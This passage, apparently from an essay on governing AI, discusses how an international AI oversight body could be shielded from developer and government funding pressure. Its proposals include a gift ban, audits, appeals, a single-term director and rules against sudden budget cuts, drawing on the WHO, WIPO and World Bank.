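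An AI body should adopt a version of the WHO ban that covers every developer it oversees. Gifts in kind are a particular danger. A company could offer $50 million of free computing time, a quarter of the body's yearly budget, at little cost to itself if the chips would otherwise be idle. Staff on loan from developers would raise the same problem.

Rules like these tend to weaken over time. Daugirdas cites the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore on the "normalization of deviance", in which an exception that people once debated seriously comes to seem routine. She thinks the danger is greater where many staff have short contracts, because those staff may not know why a rule exists or feel much obligation to protect the organisation. Donors can also get around the rules by putting their demands in an informal understanding instead of a contract, or by taking their money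 to an organisation that asks fewer questions.

In a 2026 document, the United Nations stated that its Charter rules out donor-driven oversight and conditions that imply outside influence, but that same year American diplomats made nine reforms a condition of releasing more money. An AI body would need some way to enforce such rules. Daugirdas points to the World Bank, which checks compliance with its lending rules through random audits and reviews of finished projects, and lets people harmed by a breach complain to an independent body. For donations, an outside auditor with the power to order a refund might serve the same purpose.

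### Who disciplines a body that nobody can starve

If these safeguards worked, neither a company nor a government could easily punish the body by withholding money. That independence would be dangerous if the body's managers became wasteful, mistreated staff or exceeded their mandate. WIPO's fee income protected it in the dispute over computers for North Korea, even though some of the criticism was justified.

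One answer is for members to control the body's leadership more than its money. They could appoint the director for a single term and dismiss the director for serious misconduct. A single term would remove the temptation to please governments before a second election, but members could not reward good work with a second term or punish mediocre work by refusing one. The power to dismiss works only if members are willing to use it, and WIPO's members chose to keep Gurry.

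Courts and review panels can deal with illegal decisions without depending on a political majority. A developer denied a licence should be able to appeal, and so should outsiders who think the body has been too lenient. If outsiders could not appeal, nearly all the lawsuits would come from companies and would push the body towards leniency. Courts and panels are less useful against waste or poor judgement, which may be legal.

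Members could also keep control of the budget but give up the power to cut it suddenly. For example, a cut of more than 10 per cent might require a two-thirds vote and take effect a year later. If members could not agree on a new budget, the old one would continue, as it does at WIPO. A broad majority could then shrink a body that no longer served its purpose, but no single government could close it. However, a government that gathered just over a third of the votes to block a cut could also protect a badly run body it found convenient.

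A more demanding version would make the levy expire every ten years unless members renewed it. As with the American drug fees, the industry could then use each renewal to ask for something in return. If members wanted a regular review, it would be safer to let the levy continue unless they voted to end it. The companies could still lobby for abolition, but the levy would stay in place if governments failed to agree.
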